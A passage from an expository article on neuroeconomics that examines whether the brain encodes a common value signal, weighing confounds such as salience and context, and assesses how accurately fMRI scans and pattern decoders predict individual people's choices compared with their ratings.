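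In people, the causal evidence comes mostly from injuries. Damage to the vmPFC has long been associated with indecision and poor judgement, especially about money, according to *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023). Knudsen and Wallis, in *Taking stock of value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, note that people with orbitofrontal damage have trouble making decisions but keep their other mental abilities. However, injuries are rarely confined to one region, and they remove everything a region does. They show that the region matters for choosing, but not that it carries a value signal, because a region that kept track of the task or directed attention would matter too.

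### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain usually computes values, though they accept that it can when it has to. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car takes the orange, and someone who needs to get across town takes the car, without either of them working out what the two are worth. Even in harder choices, people can use shortcuts, such as comparing flats on price and looking at size only if the prices are close. In laboratory studies where people can choose which facts to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, which would be an odd way to calculate a total score for each option.

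Economists can accept this, because they use value to describe choices and don't have to believe that anyone calculates it. Milton Friedman compared people to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he knew geometry. Neuroeconomists make the stronger claim that the brain calculates value.

Learning doesn't require stored values either. Hayden and Niv describe the actor-critic, a type of artificial intelligence algorithm that some researchers think resembles learning in the brain. Its critic estimates how well things are going overall, and its actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than that estimate. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it always chooses the third action. This policy is as good as any, but the weights don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third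 or that the second is better than the first. An observer who read the weights as values would wrongly conclude that the fourth action is worthless.

People sometimes behave as if they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options won more often and, in a separate pair, which of two options lost less often. Later they chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair. They tended to choose the one from the losing pair, which had been the better choice there, although anyone comparing true values would take the option that sometimes wins. But a value signal that the brain had rescaled to fit each pair could produce the same mistake, so the experiment doesn't rule out value signals.

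Sripada defends the common currency against these objections. He argues that an actor-critic still has to combine food, safety and everything else into one measure of reward in order to learn, so it uses the currency during learning even if it doesn't when choosing. People also have to decide which shortcut to use, and experiments suggest they weigh a shortcut's likely accuracy against the time it takes. He concedes that a person using a shortcut does not choose directly on the basis of the options' values.

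Even if much of this defence is right, it may not help anyone decode a preference. If values guided the man only when he learned, years ago, to order soup, his brain may carry no value for soup as he looks at the menu today. And if he is using a shortcut, the value that guides his choice is that of the shortcut.

### Signals that resemble value

Even a signal that rises with value may reflect something else, and the best-documented alternative is salience. A large prize and a large fine both grab attention, but only the prize is valuable. Most experiments offer only rewards, so salience and value rise together.

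Bartra and colleagues separated value from salience by sorting studies according to whether people stood to gain or to lose. In the anterior insula and much of the striatum, activity tended to rise with the size of both rewards and penalties, as expected of a salience signal. Among 11 studies of people waiting to win or avoid losing money, 9 found that the same spot in the right striatum became more active as the outcome got worse. The vmPFC and the front of the ventral striatum looked more like true value regions, although few studies had tested how they respond to penalties of different sizes. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017), an experiment with 18 people, found that the ventral striatum tracked both value and salience, while the vmPFC tracked value with no detectable effect of salience. A strong response to the tripe in the man's striatum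 could therefore mean either that he loves it or that he is appalled by it.

Attention can also cause trouble by changing preferences. Hayden and Niv cite experiments in which people came to prefer an item after the experimenters directed more attention to it, though the item itself had not changed. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex shifted with the preference, so a decoder would have the same bias. Where people look also affects what researchers find in the scanner. In *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* (2026), vmPFC activity fell as the accumulated difference in value between two options grew, but rose with that difference when the researchers weighted it by where people had been looking.

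Confidence is a third candidate. In 2015 Maël Lebreton and colleagues reported that vmPFC activity rises with people's confidence in their ratings as well as with the ratings themselves. People are often surest about the things they love or hate. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017) pooled 466 experiments and found that the vmPFC also overlaps with the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people are not busy with a task. So some of the extra activity for a favourite snack could come from the choice being easy.

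An option's value also depends on the person's goal. *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of a castaway who needs a chair to burn, for whom a wooden chair is worth more than a metal one, however comfortable the metal one is. In most experiments the goal is to pick the best item, so the most rewarding item is always the one that fits the goal. In 2019 Romy Frömer and colleagues separated reward from fit with the goal by asking people to pick sometimes the best item from a set and sometimes the worst. Activity in regions usually linked to value mostly followed how well the options fitted the instruction, though the researchers also found separate signals of reward.

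Later work supports a milder version of this. In *Task state representations in vmPFC mediate relevant and irrelevant value signals* (2023), Moneta, Garvert and colleagues had 35 people alternate between a task in which colour predicted rewards and one in which motion did. Values that mattered to the current task dominated vmPFC activity, but values that no longer mattered were also detectable. In *Distinct contributions of prefrontal, parietal, and cingulate signals to exploratory decisions* (2026), the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of whatever people were about to do, whether accepting an offer or exploring further. By contrast, *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* (2018) found no sign that the vmPFC's coding of value shifted when people pursued different goals in choosing food or dealing with others. The safest reading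 is that vmPFC activity often reflects value for the task at hand, so a researcher who wants to know what someone likes has to use a task that is about liking.

### The same soup on two menus

The signal for an item can also change with the other items on offer, even if the person likes it just as much. In a 1999 experiment that Hayden and Niv discuss, neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse.

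One mechanism that would produce this is divisive normalisation, in which the brain divides the response to each option by a total that includes all the options. Suppose that a bread roll is worth 2 to the man, soup 6 and steak 12, and that the signal for an option with value *v* is

signal = 100 × *v* / (2 + sum of the values on the menu)

The 2 in the denominator is a constant, chosen here to keep the numbers simple.

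| Menu | Signal for roll | Signal for soup | Signal for steak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll and soup | 20 | 60 | |
| Soup and steak | | 30 | 60 |
| All three | 9 | 27 | 55 |

The soup's signal halves when steak replaces the roll. A researcher who compared signals across menus would conclude that the man likes soup on the first menu as much as steak on the second, although steak is worth twice as much to him. Within each menu, the order is always right. If the signals could be measured exactly, the ratios within each menu would also be right, and the researcher could use the soup to compare steak with the roll. Soup is worth three rolls and steak is worth two soups, so steak is worth six rolls. But BOLD has no natural zero, so a researcher could not simply take these ratios from a real scan.

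Real neurons also adjust to the range of values on offer. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), when the range doubles, the firing of an offer value cell rises half as steeply with value. If nothing corrected for this, monkeys would make arbitrary errors whenever two juices were offered in different ranges. Their preferences stayed the same, so later stages of the decision must undo the rescaling. A researcher recording from the earlier stage would have to undo it too, which requires knowing what else had been on offer.

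Hayden and Niv go further, arguing that a signal that depends on the alternatives comes after the comparison rather than feeding into it, and holds no more information than the choice does. That seems too strong for the example above, where the signals show how far apart the options are as well as which is valued more. But it is a fair objection to any claim to have read the "true" value of soup from one menu.

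Choices can also depend on which options are available. Sripada gives the example of an employer who is torn between a friendly candidate and a hard-working one. Adding a second friendly candidate tends to make the first a less frequent choice, while the hard worker is chosen about as often as before. A fixed set of values can't easily explain this. Sripada proposes that the brain builds up values during the decision, as attention moves back and forth between friendliness and diligence, and that the two friendly candidates share the gains in value whenever attention is on friendliness. This explanation preserves the idea of a common currency, but it implies that a person partly constructs value while deciding.

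Recent research suggests that the brain has both general and context-dependent value codes. Fransen (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Adaptive Value Computation in the Human Brain*, used fMRI to study how people value objects with several features as their goals change. Visual areas represented the features the same way whatever the goal. The vmPFC and orbitofrontal cortex represented what each feature was worth given the current goal, and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex combined these values into one overall value. Fransen also recorded from single neurons in people. Before a choice, neurons in several frontal regions tracked the values of both pictures and actions. Neurons in the vmPFC tracked the value of the chosen picture, while those in the anterior cingulate tracked the value of the chosen action. Gutierrez, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid value learning reveals generalized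 and context-dependent codes in frontal cortex*, also report both kinds of code.

These results agree with the Dublin experiment, which also found the general code higher up than the codes for particular goods. They don't fit the idea of a single value region that a scanner could read. Whether choices always require an overall value is still an open question, according to *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a systematic review from August 2026.

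### One person's scale

If the hypothesis is right, and researchers find the signal and correct it for the options on offer, they could compare how much one man wants soup with how much he wants a sandwich or an hour in the sun. They still could not compare his desire for soup with someone else's.

The reason is partly mathematical. If soup is worth 6 to Ana and a sandwich 4, while for Ben they are worth 60 and 40, both will order the soup. Multiplying all of a person's values by ten doesn't change their choices if they always choose the option with the higher value, so the choices used to calibrate a decoder can't determine the size of its units. Measuring the brain directly doesn't determine it either. Ben's BOLD response may be larger than Ana's because of his blood vessels, and if his neurons adjust to the range of things he is used to, the same firing rate may represent different amounts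 of value in each of them.

*Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice* (2025) compared people with anorexia nervosa and healthy volunteers. The two groups valued the foods very differently, yet in both, vmPFC activity was weakly related to each person's own valuations, with no detectable difference between the groups. This weak signal followed what a food was worth to the person in the scanner, so comparing two people's scans would not show who wants a food more.

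## How well does fMRI predict what one person will choose?

Predicting one person's choice requires a signal that tends to be higher for the option they go on to choose, but the signal doesn't have to be comparable across people. Activity in the vmPFC and the nucleus accumbens fits this description on average. From 2007 onwards, several teams measured how often brain scans could correctly predict one person's choice. Most got about 60% of choices right, compared with 50% for guessing. People's own ratings predicted their choices much better.

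### Shopping in a scanner

In the best-known experiment, a shopping task reported in *Neural Predictors of Purchases* (2007), Knutson, Rick and colleagues gave 26 people $20 to spend in each of two scanning sessions. On each trial, a shopper saw a product and then its price, for four seconds each, and then had four seconds to decide whether to buy it. The 80 products included DVDs, headphones and a Stanford sweatshirt, all offered at a quarter of their retail price. To make the choices real, the experimenters picked one trial at random after each session and carried out the shopper's decision.

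In each trial, the researchers measured activity in the NAcc while the shopper looked at the product. While the price was on the screen, they measured activity in the medial prefrontal cortex (MPFC), which overlaps with the vmPFC, and in the right insula. Higher activity in the NAcc and MPFC went with buying, and higher activity in the insula went with refusing. In cross-validation, a model based on these measurements predicted purchases with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

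Shoppers bought only about 30% of the products, so always predicting a refusal would have been right about 70% of the time. To bring this baseline down to 50%, Knutson and colleagues discarded refusals at random until each shopper had as many purchases as refusals, which left 1,150 trials. This is a fair way to test whether brain activity carries any information about the choice, but it doesn't show how useful the model would be on ordinary trials. Suppose the model correctly predicts 60% of purchases and 60% of refusals. A prediction of "yes" then has a Bayes factor of 1.5, which raises the probability of a purchase from 30% to 39%. A refusal is still more likely, so predicting "no" on every trial would be the most accurate strategy.

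The 60% may also be slightly too high. The researchers had predicted in advance which regions would matter, but they used the same shoppers' data to locate those regions exactly and to choose the right insula over the left.

Shoppers saw every product twice in a session, so the model's accuracy can also be compared with their own consistency. The second time, they bought 87% of the products they had bought the first time and refused 95% of those they had refused. If purchases and refusals were equally common, predicting that a shopper would repeat the first choice would be right 91% of the time. Some of this consistency may come from shoppers remembering their answers from a few minutes earlier. Still, inconsistent choices can't explain most of the model's errors.

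After leaving the scanner, shoppers rated how much they wanted each product and how much they would pay for it. Knutson and colleagues fitted models to 3,909 trials using the ratings, the brain activity or both. They measured fit with pseudo-R², which is 0 if a model does no better than giving every trial the same probability of a purchase, and 1 if it predicts every choice with certainty. The last column below converts each pseudo-R² into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the shopper's actual choice.

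| Model | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every trial | 0 | 54.8% |
| Brain activity | 0.105 | 58.4% |
| Ratings | 0.528 | 75.3% |
| Ratings and brain activity | 0.533 | 75.5% |

Even the 0.105 overstates what the brain measurements contributed. Each fitted model also had a separate baseline for each shopper, because some people buy more than others. In Knutson and colleagues' supplementary analyses, a model with only these baselines and the price reached 0.081, and adding brain activity raised this to 0.106.

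Adding brain activity to the ratings raised pseudo-R² by only 0.005, although all three regions were statistically significant. With 3,909 trials, even a tiny effect can be distinguished from zero. NAcc activity had a correlation of 0.12 with purchases and accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in them, while ratings of how much shoppers wanted each product had a correlation of 0.59 and accounted for 35%. The coefficients for brain activity shrank by about a third when the ratings were included, because the ratings already contained some of the information in NAcc activity.

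The comparison somewhat favors the ratings, because shoppers gave them after making their choices and may have adjusted them to match. Since only the brain data came before the choice, the researchers left ratings out of the cross-validation, so there is no out-of-sample score for ratings to compare with the 60%. But they also tried replacing each shopper's own ratings with the average ratings for each product, which one shopper's adjustments could hardly affect. This model reached 0.153, so average ratings predicted a shopper's choice better than activity in that shopper's brain did.

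Knutson and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments with eight men in each. In one, adding brain activity to ratings raised pseudo-R² from 0.395 to 0.425. In the other, it rose from 0.531 to 0.534, and none of the three brain regions contributed significantly.

Later authors have sometimes reported the result backwards. The 2023 article *Implicit IAT Measures and Neurophysiological fNIRS Markers in Response to High-Engagement Advertising* states that the brain data predicted purchases more accurately than ratings alone. Only the brain data and ratings combined did that, and by a very small margin.

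### Choices that came as a surprise

Knutson's shoppers knew they were about to choose, so the scanner may have recorded the decision itself. Predicting a choice only seconds before it happens has little practical use. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013) tried the more useful task of predicting choices from brain activity recorded before people knew they would have to choose.

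Researchers scanned 35 hungry people and kept the data from the 27 who held still enough. Each person saw pictures of 100 snacks three times, knowing that they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of them. They learned only after leaving the scanner that they would choose between pairs of snacks, and that one of their choices might decide what they ate.

The first ten people chose from 200 pairs of snacks, in which the same snacks appeared repeatedly. The decoder's accuracy was well above 80%, which the researchers thought was implausibly high. They traced it to the overlap between the snacks used to train the decoder and those used to test it.

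Suppose a woman picks crisps over raisins, and raisins over olives, in the pairs used for training. Among about 45,000 voxels, there is probably one that happened to respond strongly only to the crisps, another only to the raisins and a third only to the olives. Training can give these voxels weights of 1, 0 and −1, so the decoder will correctly predict that she picks crisps over olives in a test pair. It does this only by identifying the snacks from the voxels and applying the ranking from her earlier choices, which the weights have stored. It would have no basis for a prediction about a snack that was not in the training pairs.

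For the other 17 people, Smith and colleagues put each snack in only one pair, so the decoder was always tested on snacks that were not in its training data. Average accuracy was 61.3% in cross-validation that left out two of each person's 50 pairs at a time, compared with over 80% in the first group. The groups were made up of different people, but the gap suggests how much item recognition can inflate a score.

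### The people who were predictable

Accuracy for individuals ranged from 44% to 76%. The decoder performed significantly above chance for nine of the 17 participants, predicting 68.2% of their choices correctly, compared with 53.5% for the other eight. The researchers picked out those nine because of their high scores, so the 68.2% probably overstates the accuracy for people on whom the method works.

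If all 17 people were equally predictable, with a true accuracy of 61.3%, their scores would still vary by chance because each is based on only 50 choices. About seven people would get the 32 or more correct predictions needed for significance, and their average would be about 68%. The 68.2% is therefore roughly what we would expect even if nobody were more predictable than anyone else. The best estimate of accuracy for a new volunteer is 61%. Smith and colleagues tried to distinguish the two groups, but accuracy was unrelated to head movement, to how quickly people responded to occasional test questions, or to how widely their snack ratings varied.

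The decoder's calibration is better evidence that people really did differ. A set of forecasts is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Good calibration isn't enough on its own, because someone who gave every snack a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless. But it matters if someone acts on the forecasts. A system that orders lunch for the man in the café might reasonably go ahead if the forecast gives a 95% chance that he wants the soup, and ask him if the chance is 55%.

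Overall, the decoder was overconfident. It gave the snack it predicted an average probability of 72.7%, but was right 61.3% of the time. For the nine predictable people, however, its more confident predictions were more accurate. The most confident fifth of predictions averaged 93% and were right 84% of the time, while the least confident fifth averaged 54% and were right 57% of the time. For the other eight people, confidence had no relationship to accuracy. Sorting people by how many of their choices the decoder predicted correctly would not easily create this difference, because that total counts confident and unconfident predictions equally.

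The decoder assigned its predictions an average probability of 72.6% for the eight people for whom it failed and 72.9% for the nine for whom it worked. A system relying on it would therefore have to test each new person on known choices to find out whether its probabilities could be trusted.

At the end, participants rated how much they liked each snack on a scale from −3 to 3. In the 50-pair version of the task, they had chosen the snack they rated higher 85% of the time. As in the shopping experiment, the ratings came after the choices, and Smith and colleagues thought people were likely to give ratings that justified their choices. The researchers wanted to show that this kind of prediction was possible at all, and deliberately left open whether a scan adds anything to ratings. The ratings might also have predicted most of the choices the decoder got right.

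The 61% accuracy also doesn't show that the decoder was detecting value specifically. Accuracy fell when the researchers used only the ventral striatum and the vmPFC, the two regions with the strongest evidence of a value signal. They point out that attention and arousal tend to rise with value, so voxels that track either one can help predict choices. This isn't a problem if the goal is only to predict what a person will pick, but a researcher who wants to measure what the person values again risks confusing value with salience.

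### Real choices and new items

Accuracy figures from different experiments are hard to compare without knowing whether the choices had consequences and whether the decoder was tested on new items. Three other experiments are often mentioned alongside these two. Maël Lebreton and colleagues published the first in 2009; Tusche, Bode and Haynes reported the second in *Neural responses to unattended products predict later consumer choices* (2010); and Ifat Levy and colleagues published the third in 2011.

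| Experiment | Task in the scanner | What the researchers compared with brain activity | Real choices? | New items? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebreton, 2009 | Judging the age of faces, houses and paintings | Ratings of the same items | No choices | No prediction test | None |
| Tusche and colleagues | Rating cars, or being distracted while cars appeared | Later decisions about buying the cars | No | No | Over 75% |
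| Levy, 2011 | Looking at goods, with occasional purchase decisions | Later choices between pairs of the goods | Yes | No | 56% |
| Smith and colleagues | Looking at snacks | Later choices between pairs of snacks | Yes | Yes | 61% |

Lebreton's experiment gave researchers a reason to try predicting choices from brain activity during passive viewing. Even when people were thinking about how old a painting was, activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum rose with how highly they rated it in a separate task. But this is a correlation, and the shopping experiment showed that even a reliable correlation can produce very weak predictions.

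Tusche and colleagues reported the highest accuracy in the table. They predicted decisions equally well whether or not people had paid attention to the cars, which suggests that the brain evaluates products automatically. However, nobody was really going to buy a car, and the decoder was tested on cars it had been trained on. Its accuracy may therefore be inflated by item recognition, as Smith's first results were, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence that the method was better.

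Levy's team avoided that problem differently. They used a separate lottery task to find each person's value regions, then showed 12 people 20 goods and measured those regions' response to each. They predicted that a person would choose whichever good had produced more activity. This rule had no weights to train on the person's choices, so it could not store a ranking of the goods. It was right 56% of the time. It did better when the goods were further apart when ranked by brain activity, reaching 83% for the top good against the bottom one, though that figure rests on only 12 pairs, one per person.

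In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) predicted choices between food packages with 61.2% accuracy at best. One of the brain regions that produced this result processes visual information, so the decoder may have been responding partly to how the packages looked.

### How measurement error lowers accuracy

People in Levy's experiment chose between all 190 possible pairs of goods twice, and changed their choice only 9.3% of the time. Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data in *Neural Random Utility* to find out why brain activity predicted such consistent choices so badly.

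Their neural random utility model builds on the standard way economists describe noisy choices. A person picks item *i* over item *j* if

*v*ᵢ + *η*ᵢ > *v*ⱼ + *η*ⱼ

Here *v* is subjective value and *η* is random noise that arises when the person compares the options and acts. The bigger the gap in value, the less often the noise reverses the choice. Researchers can't see *v*, and have to work with a brain measurement *B*:

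*B*ᵢ = *a* + *γv*ᵢ + *μ*ᵢ

The numbers *a* and *γ* convert value into units of BOLD signal, and *μ* is measurement error. Scanner noise and picking the wrong voxels contribute to this error, as may small changes in an item's value between the scan and the choice.

Measurement error can put two items in the wrong order, which leads to a wrong prediction. It also makes the link between brain activity and choice look weaker than it is. When one item appears to produce far more activity than another, part of the gap is usually error, so people choose the item with the higher measured activity less reliably than they would if the whole gap were due to value. A model fitted to such data will underestimate how much a true difference in value affects choice.

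Webb and colleagues used the repeated choices to estimate the size of the measurement error. Noise in choosing is different each time, so if it caused most of the mismatches between choices and brain activity, people would often have switched when they saw a pair again. Measurement error for a pair is the same both times, because both predictions use the same scans. People rarely switched, so most of the mismatch had to come from measurement error. Its standard deviation was about 4.7 times that of the noise in choosing, so it made up over 95% of their combined variance. Correcting for it made the estimated effect of brain activity on choice about five times as large.

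A made-up example shows the effect of an error that large. Suppose soup is worth 2 units more than a sandwich to the man in the café, and the noise in his choices has a standard deviation of 1 unit. He will choose the soup about 98% of the time. If the scan measures the difference in value with an error of 4.7 units, the soup will come out ahead only about 66% of the time, and predictions based on the scan will match his choice equally often. If the error were purely random, averaging over four times as many scans would halve it and raise accuracy to about 79%.

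More scanning may not help much in practice. Levy's team had already averaged 11 measurements of each item, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method somewhat overestimates the error, because pairs that share an item are not independent. More seriously, the model assumes that the region encodes value. If the man has a lasting preference for soup that his MPFC doesn't reflect, the model will count the gap as measurement error, and no amount of scanning will remove it.

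Knowing the typical size of the error also doesn't show its direction for a particular pair, so the correction did little for accuracy. When Webb and colleagues let the relationship between activity and choice differ from person to person, accuracy on the data used to fit the model rose from about 56% to 60%. The gain came from three people for whom the model predicted the good that had produced *less* activity. As in Smith's experiment, the method worked for only some people. Six of the 12 showed a clear positive relationship between MPFC activity and choice, and for the other six the researchers couldn't distinguish the relationship from zero.

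Webb and colleagues then compared brain activity with two pieces of public information, the price of each good and its average star rating on Amazon. These predicted choices with about 65% accuracy, better than brain activity alone. Adding brain activity raised accuracy to about 70%. These figures measure how well the models fitted the choices used to build them, although the researchers report similar results when they held back half the data.

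A gain of five percentage points is the most encouraging evidence in these experiments that a scan can improve predictions. But price and star ratings reflect only what the public thinks of a product, so information about the individual could easily improve on them. In Knutson's experiment, where the researchers had each shopper's own ratings, brain activity added almost nothing. A fairer test would collect people's ratings before they choose, use them to predict choices between new items, and count how many more choices the model gets right when it also has the brain data. None of the three teams, Knutson's, Smith's or Webb's, ran such a test.

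## What do pattern decoders add to single brain regions?

Smith and colleagues' decoder predicted snack choices less accurately when they restricted it to the ventral striatum and the vmPFC. Multivariate pattern analysis uses information in combinations of voxels, rather than the average activity of one region, and can distinguish cases that no single voxel can.

Suppose a woman in a scanner looks at six snacks and likes three of them. Voxel A responds slightly more to those three, but its signal also rises and falls with her breathing, which affects blood flow throughout the brain. Voxel B's signal changes only with her breathing.

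| Snack | Does she like it? | Voxel A | Voxel B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisps | Yes | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Chocolate | Yes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Nuts | Yes | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Olives | No | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Liquorice | No | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Raisins | No | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The best cut-off on voxel A sorts four of the six snacks correctly, and voxel B does no better than guessing. Averaging the two voxels, as a study of a single region would, also gets at most four right. Subtracting B from A removes the effect of breathing and sorts all six correctly.

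This decoder gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, even though B's average activity is the same for snacks she likes and snacks she doesn't. A researcher who treated the weights as a map of value would wrongly conclude that B responds to dislike.

A real decoder may have tens of thousands of weights, which makes it very easy to fit noise. Regularisation reduces this problem by penalising large weights. In a common version called ridge regression, the computer looks for the weights, *w*, that minimise

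sum of squared prediction errors + *λ* × (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²)

The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty on large weights, and researchers usually choose it by cross-validation. Suppose two neighbouring voxels carry the same signal but have separate noise. A weight of 1 on one voxel adds 1 to the sum in brackets, while a weight of 0.5 on each adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The penalty is therefore smaller when the voxels share the weight, which also averages out some of the noise. Another version, the lasso, penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Lee, Bradlow and Kable (2022) designed a faster algorithm for whole-brain decoders that lets users decide after fitting how much accuracy to give up for a simpler model.

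To build a decoder that works on people it wasn't trained on, researchers first warp everyone's scans to fit a standard brain. Fine patterns differ from person to person, so these decoders depend mostly on coarser ones. A decoder of this kind is called a brain signature if its weights stay fixed after training.

### Reverse inference with a measured error rate

Inferring a mental state from a pattern is still reverse inference, but testing the decoder on new data shows how often it is wrong. Researchers record the results in a confusion matrix, which counts how often the decoder gives each answer for each true state. Here is one for a made-up decoder that guesses whether the woman likes a snack.

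| | Decoder answers "likes it" | Decoder answers "dislikes it" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 snacks she likes | 70 | 30 |
| 100 snacks she dislikes | 40 | 60 |

These counts give the likelihoods for Bayes' rule. An answer of "likes it" has a Bayes factor of 70/40, or 1.75. If she likes half of all snacks, there is a 64% chance that she likes this one, given that answer. If she likes only a fifth of them, the chance is 30%.

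Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson (2009), in *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function by Classifying Mental States*, tested whether a decoder could identify the task someone was doing if that person's scans were not in its training data. They used scans of 130 people across eight tasks, including reading, rhyming, remembering and taking risks. The decoder named the right task 80% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. According to slides from the Poldrack Lab, a decoder limited to voxels where activity fell during the tasks still got 51% right. The database studies left out the information in these decreases because they counted how often a region became active.

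If the decoder's errors were spread evenly over the seven wrong tasks, its output would be "reading" for 80% of people who were reading and about 2.9% of people doing any other task. That gives a Bayes factor of about 28, compared with 2.3 for inferring language from activity in Broca's area and 8.6 for inferring reward from activity in the accumbens. The comparison favors the decoder because it had to rule out only seven alternatives, while the database figures compared language or reward with everything else in the literature.

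The lab later tried 26 tasks with 338 people, and accuracy fell to 47%, mainly because there were more possible wrong answers. Guessing would be right only about 4% of the time if the tasks were equally common, and under the same assumption about mistakes, the Bayes factor is still about 22.

These figures hold only for the tasks in the training data. If someone in the scanner were listening to music, the first decoder would still classify the activity as one of its eight tasks, possibly with high confidence. The confusion matrix has no row for music, so readers can't use it to judge how much to trust that answer. The tasks also differed in what people saw and how they responded, so identifying the right task doesn't show that the decoder detected a particular mental process.

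Researchers have since tried to build decoders that can identify a wider range of mental states. In *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017), Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues argued that a decoder should be able to identify many mental states in any combination and take prior information into account. In *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022), Menuet, Meudec and colleagues trained neural networks on tens of thousands of brain images to label the mental processes involved in studies the networks had not seen.

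A decoder of preferences between two snacks needs only three categories, because the person prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent. The greater risk is a change of situation, because a confusion matrix from a laboratory snack task may not apply to a restaurant menu, even though the possible answers are the same.

### Detecting a reward

Some signatures are designed to detect reward itself. In *A neural signature of reward*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2022) used data from 21 studies with 2,691 participants, but trained their signature on only one of those studies. In that study, people guessed whether a hidden card was higher or lower than 5, winning $1 if they were right and losing 50 cents if they were wrong. The researchers averaged each person's brain activity after wins into one map and after losses into another. They trained the signature on 392 people and tested it on 98 others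 by checking which of each person's two maps was more similar to it. The win map was more similar in 99% of cases.

The signature also worked in other games with money. It distinguished success from failure with 94% accuracy in a task where people earned money by pressing a button quickly. In a trust game, it distinguished partners who shared their profits from partners who kept them with 81% accuracy. But it failed when the reward was a taste. When teenagers sipped chocolate milkshake or a tasteless liquid, the milkshake produced brain activity more similar to the signature than the tasteless liquid did in only 48% of them.

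A team in the Netherlands trained a Brain Reward Signature on 39 people who could win or lose €5 by pressing a button in time. It distinguished wins from losses with 92% accuracy, both in cross-validation and in 12 people who did a similar task in the United States. Among 1,084 people playing the card game, accuracy was 73%.

The team also tried the signature on a task without money, in which people who pressed the button too slowly had to look at a disgusting picture. It distinguished news of success from news of failure with 92% accuracy. The participants were the same 39 people whose scans the team had used to train the signature, so the result shows that it transfers to a new task, but not that it would do so in new people.

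### Ranking two rewards

Telling a win from a loss is much easier than telling which of two rewards someone prefers. The 12 people in the American sample could win €5 or €1, or the equivalent in dollars, and the Brain Reward Signature could not reliably distinguish the two wins from each other or either one from winning nothing. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small. But almost everyone prefers €5 to €1, so a signature that can't rank those amounts is unlikely to show whether someone prefers soup or a sandwich.

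Chang and colleagues came closer to measuring a preference by using scans of people who had gone ten hours without food on one day and ten hours without company on another. On the hungry day, the signature responded more to pictures of food than to pictures of flowers in 83% of participants, and more to food than to pictures of people in 77%. The most convincing comparison used the same food pictures on both days, so differences between pictures could not explain the result. The response was higher on the hungry day in 70% of participants. Isolation had no such effect on the response to pictures of people, which was higher on the isolated day in only 47%.

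Chang and colleagues also applied the signature to 16 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. For each person, they averaged brain activity over all the accepted gambles and over all the rejected ones, then compared the two averages. They report that the signature classified decisions with 94% accuracy, which means it was right for 15 of the 16 people, not for 94% of individual decisions.

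Averaging over many trials can produce high accuracy even when the signal is weak. Suppose that, when one accepted gamble is compared with one rejected gamble, the signature's response is higher for the accepted one only 60% of the time. If the noise is independent across gambles, averaging 40 of each kind would raise the accuracy to about 95%. The signature could therefore reach 94% even if its predictions of single decisions are no better than those in the shopping and snack experiments.

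People also accepted more gambles as the possible gain rose and fewer as the possible loss rose, so an observer who knew the stakes could have predicted many decisions without a scan. The signature's response fell as possible losses grew but did not reliably rise with possible gains, which is a serious weakness for ranking two attractive options.

In 2023 Leonie Koban and colleagues tried to predict a lasting trait instead of a single choice. They studied delay discounting, the tendency to value rewards less the longer one has to wait for them. Someone who takes $20 today over $30 next month discounts steeply. The researchers trained a decoder on brain scans of 110 people making such choices. Its predictions correlated with people's actual discounting at 0.49 in cross-validation and at 0.45 in a separate group of 145, where they accounted for about 20% of the differences between people. But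 the researchers measured actual discounting from people's choices, so anyone who wants to know how steeply someone discounts can offer them a few such choices without scanning them.

One of Koban's results suggests that the scans contained information the choices did not. The signature's response differed between lean and overweight people, although their discounting did not differ significantly. The two groups could value the future differently in a way that their choices were too noisy to reveal. The difference in response could also come from metabolism or blood flow and have nothing to do with preference.

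### Training on many tasks

A decoder trained on one experiment can learn quirks of that experiment. In a 2025 abstract for the Society for NeuroEconomics, Sangil Lee and colleagues describe a preference decoder they trained on data from 22 tasks. They weighted the tasks equally so that none could dominate.

Whole-brain decoders trained on a single dataset predicted preferences less accurately than average vmPFC activity did. Decoders trained on several tasks were more accurate than both vmPFC activity and decoders trained specifically on the task being predicted.

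Lee and colleagues then looked for areas where activity consistently rose or fell with the decoder's predictions, and found only the vmPFC. They suggest that many of the decoder's weights elsewhere in the brain cancel noise, as voxel B did in the snack example. If so, the vmPFC is still the main place to find the value signal. The abstract gives no accuracy figures, so it does not show whether the decoder improves on the roughly 60% accuracy of earlier experiments, or how it compares with asking people to rate the options.

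Yao (2023) also found that activity patterns can carry over between tasks when average activity does not. In two datasets, patterns in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex represented the value of options whether their drawback was effort or risk, while average activity varied more between the tasks.

### What the decoder may be detecting instead

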